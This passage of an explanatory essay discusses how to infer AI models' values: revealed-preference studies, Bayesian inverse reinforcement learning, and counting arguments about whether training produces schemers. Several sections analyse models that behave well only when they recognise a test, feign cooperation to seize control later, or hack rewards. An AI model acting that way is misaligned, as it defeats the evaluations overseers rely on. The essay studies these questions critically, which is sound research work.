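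When outcomes are uncertain, we can't infer a model's values from its choices unless we also know the probabilities it acts on. Suppose a model diagnoses an illness when it reports a 20 per cent chance that the patient has it. If it acts on that probability and minimises expected loss, it must treat missing the illness as at least four times as bad as a false alarm, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. If it was acting on a probability of 50 per cent, it could treat the two mistakes as equally bad.

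In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four models for a probability and a diagnosis separately, then estimated the relative penalties each model attached to mistakes and to deferring the decision. These estimates accounted for 61 to 82 per cent of each model's decisions, compared with only 24 to 58 per cent for the penalties the models reported when asked. The estimated penalties had an advantage, because the researchers chose them to fit the decisions. More worryingly, the estimated penalty for deferring rose when the prompt included a probability, even one the model had given earlier.

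### Bayesian inference about a model's reward

These studies each produce a single list of utilities or costs. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, instead used Bayesian IRL to infer a distribution over reward functions. They trained copies of small language models to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward by comparing what each original model and its trained copy wrote after the same prompt.

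They represent each text o by a list of numbers φ(o), taken from inside the language model, and assume its reward is a weighted sum, θ·φ(o). The prior gives each weight in θ an independent Gaussian distribution with mean zero and the same variance. This is the maximum-entropy prior for those means and variances. The likelihood treats the trained copy's text o⁺ as preferred to the original's text o⁻, with probability

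σ(αθ·(φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻))),

where α is a fixed constant. The trained copy never actually chose between the two texts, so this preference is an assumption. It also means that the method looks for what training changed, and could miss values that both versions share.

The inferred reward ranked the trained copy's text above the original's in 75 per cent of new pairs with Llama-3.2-1B and 77 per cent with the larger Llama-3.1-8B. In a similar test with helpfulness as the reward, the figure was about 73 per cent for both models.

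Bou and colleagues then used the average inferred reward to train the original Llama-3.2-1B. When they had inferred the reward from at least two of the five batches of data, this reduced toxicity about as much as training with the true reward. When they had used only one batch, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". The inferred reward was therefore useful for this task, although it may not have matched the true reward everywhere.

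One measure of the remaining ambiguity is the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix, which is the log of the product of the variances when the weights are independent. A lower value means the posterior occupies a smaller volume, but that volume can keep shrinking while the posterior stays as wide as the prior in one direction.

The calculation also treats the weights as independent given the data, which can hide ties. Suppose the two-road commuter's rewards have independent Gaussian priors with variance 1, and we have measured the difference between them with a standard error of 0.1. As we saw earlier, each reward still has a standard deviation of about 0.71. The approximation that Bou and colleagues use would hide this tie by reducing the standard deviation to 0.10, because it gives each reward the spread it would have if we already knew the other. The log-determinant would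 be −9.2 instead of −5.3.

For Llama-3.2-1B, processing the data in five batches gave a log-determinant of −897, compared with −196 for a single batch, and almost the same accuracy. Bou and colleagues take this as evidence that their sequential method reduces ambiguity. However, exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether it processes the data in one batch or five. The difference may come from the approximation or from extra computation, since fitting each batch took as many steps as fitting all the data at once.

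The log-determinant is also a sum over the weights, so it is hard to compare between models of different sizes. Llama-3.1-8B represents text with 4,096 numbers and Llama-3.2-1B with 2,048. The larger model's log-determinant was lower, at −1,285, which would suggest less ambiguity, but its average per weight was higher, at −0.31 compared with −0.44 for the smaller model.

The uncertainty was more useful for spotting unusual text. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the variance of the inferred reward distinguished the affected text from normal text with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The toxicity classifier scored below 0.6. Some of this ability comes from the prior, because the variance of a weighted sum grows as the numbers in φ(o) move away from zero, even before the method has learned anything. *IR³* (2026) later applied IRL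 to detecting reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its designers did not intend.

### Easier and harder than studying people

Choices are much easier to collect from a language model than from a person. We can ask the same question thousands of times, without earlier answers affecting later ones, and change one detail at a time. Trhlik and colleagues collected over 1.2 million choices, and Wang and colleagues' model calls cost only about $800. We can also train a copy of the model on a known reward and check whether a method recovers that reward, as Bou and colleagues did.

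We have a reasonable idea of what matters to a commuter, such as time, tolls and scenery, but there is no agreed list for a language model, and the numbers inside it have no obvious meanings. A prior that treats all these numbers alike depends on how we describe the text, just as earlier priors depended on how we listed states.

We also can't assume that one set of values explains all of a model's choices. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines models that judge priced offers using a person's description of what they want. It notes that even if a model passed a consistency test, the result would apply only to the items and prompts tested.

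Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked how likely each was to come from a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a randomly chosen test transcript a higher probability than a randomly chosen real one about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. This shows that models can often recognise tests when asked to, but not that they behave differently as a result.

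More testing might not reveal whether a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. If such a model recognises every test, it will get the same results as a model that always behaves well, so testing will never change the odds between the two. If it fails to recognise a tenth of tests and misbehaves in half of those, each test has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it. A hundred good results would then favour the model that always behaves well by about 170 to 1. But the hundred tests must all be different, since a model that recognises a test once will probably recognise it again.

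### Counting the goals that fit training

Some researchers have tried to estimate what an AI system will value before it exists. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) considers whether a model might scheme, meaning behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Carlsmith put the probability at about 25 per cent for a somewhat better-than-human model that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and is trained with standard methods on long, realistic tasks.

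One argument for taking scheming seriously is that many different goals could lead to it. A model that wanted to make paperclips, prove theorems or copy itself might cooperate while its developers were watching, so that they didn't change its goals. There seem to be fewer goals that would make a model behave well without this motive. So, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. In our terms, these goals are tied in training, and their number is used as a prior.

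Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that this relies on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability. They show that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks memorise their training data and fail on anything new. For example, suppose a network has learned to label photographs of cats and dogs correctly. There are 1,024 ways to label ten new photographs. If all were equally likely, the network would label five photographs correctly on average, but real networks often do far better.

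The count also depends on how we divide the possibilities. Suppose ten goals fit a model's training. One is to be helpful, and the other nine lead the model to cooperate until it can seize control. If we list the model's possible behaviours after training instead of its goals, there are only two, because those nine goals all lead to the same behaviour. We could also divide helpfulness into 27 versions, according to whom the model wants to help and why.

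| What we count | Not scheming | Scheming | Probability of scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| Behaviour after training | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Goals, with 27 versions of helpfulness | 27 | 9 | 25% |

*counting arguments in ai safety*, a more recent post, compares this to a paradox about drawing a random chord across a circle. Suppose we want the probability that the chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. It is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random from the whole disc. We can't say which answer is right without knowing how someone will draw the chord.

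One reply is that few possible minds will value human happiness, however we divide them up. But this reply also gives equal weight to the ways of dividing them, so it has the same problem.

A defender of the argument could say that goals are real things inside a model, and that we should spread probability evenly over goals rather than over the behaviour they cause. Belrose considers this the most plausible way to save the argument, but rejects the view of goals it requires. Even if we accepted that view, we would still have to decide whether the 27 versions of helpfulness count as one goal or many.

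### What does training favour?

Carlsmith also gives a looser argument, which doesn't assume that all goals are equally likely. If many goals lead to scheming, then scheming deserves substantial probability until we have a reason to think training avoids it. In reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith argues that it would have been reasonable to take memorisation by neural networks seriously before seeing any results, though experiments later showed that networks often generalise well.

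This is a better use of a broad prior, because evidence can still change the answer. But it doesn't specify how much probability counts as substantial. The evidence also has to be about how training works, since good behaviour in training is consistent with both kinds of goal.

Suppose training favours goals with short descriptions, and each extra bit of description halves a goal's probability. If each of the nine scheming goals takes 6 more bits to describe than helpfulness, perhaps because the model also has to represent a plan for deceiving its developers, their combined weight is 9/64 that of helpfulness and the probability of scheming is 12 per cent. If helpfulness takes 6 more bits instead, because human wishes are complicated, the probability is 99.8 per cent. Either assumption changes the odds by a factor of 64, which is a larger effect than that of the nine-to-one count.

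We can learn something about these preferences from experiments. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the end both fitted this training perfectly, so simply counting the goals that fit would give each a probability of one half. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end.
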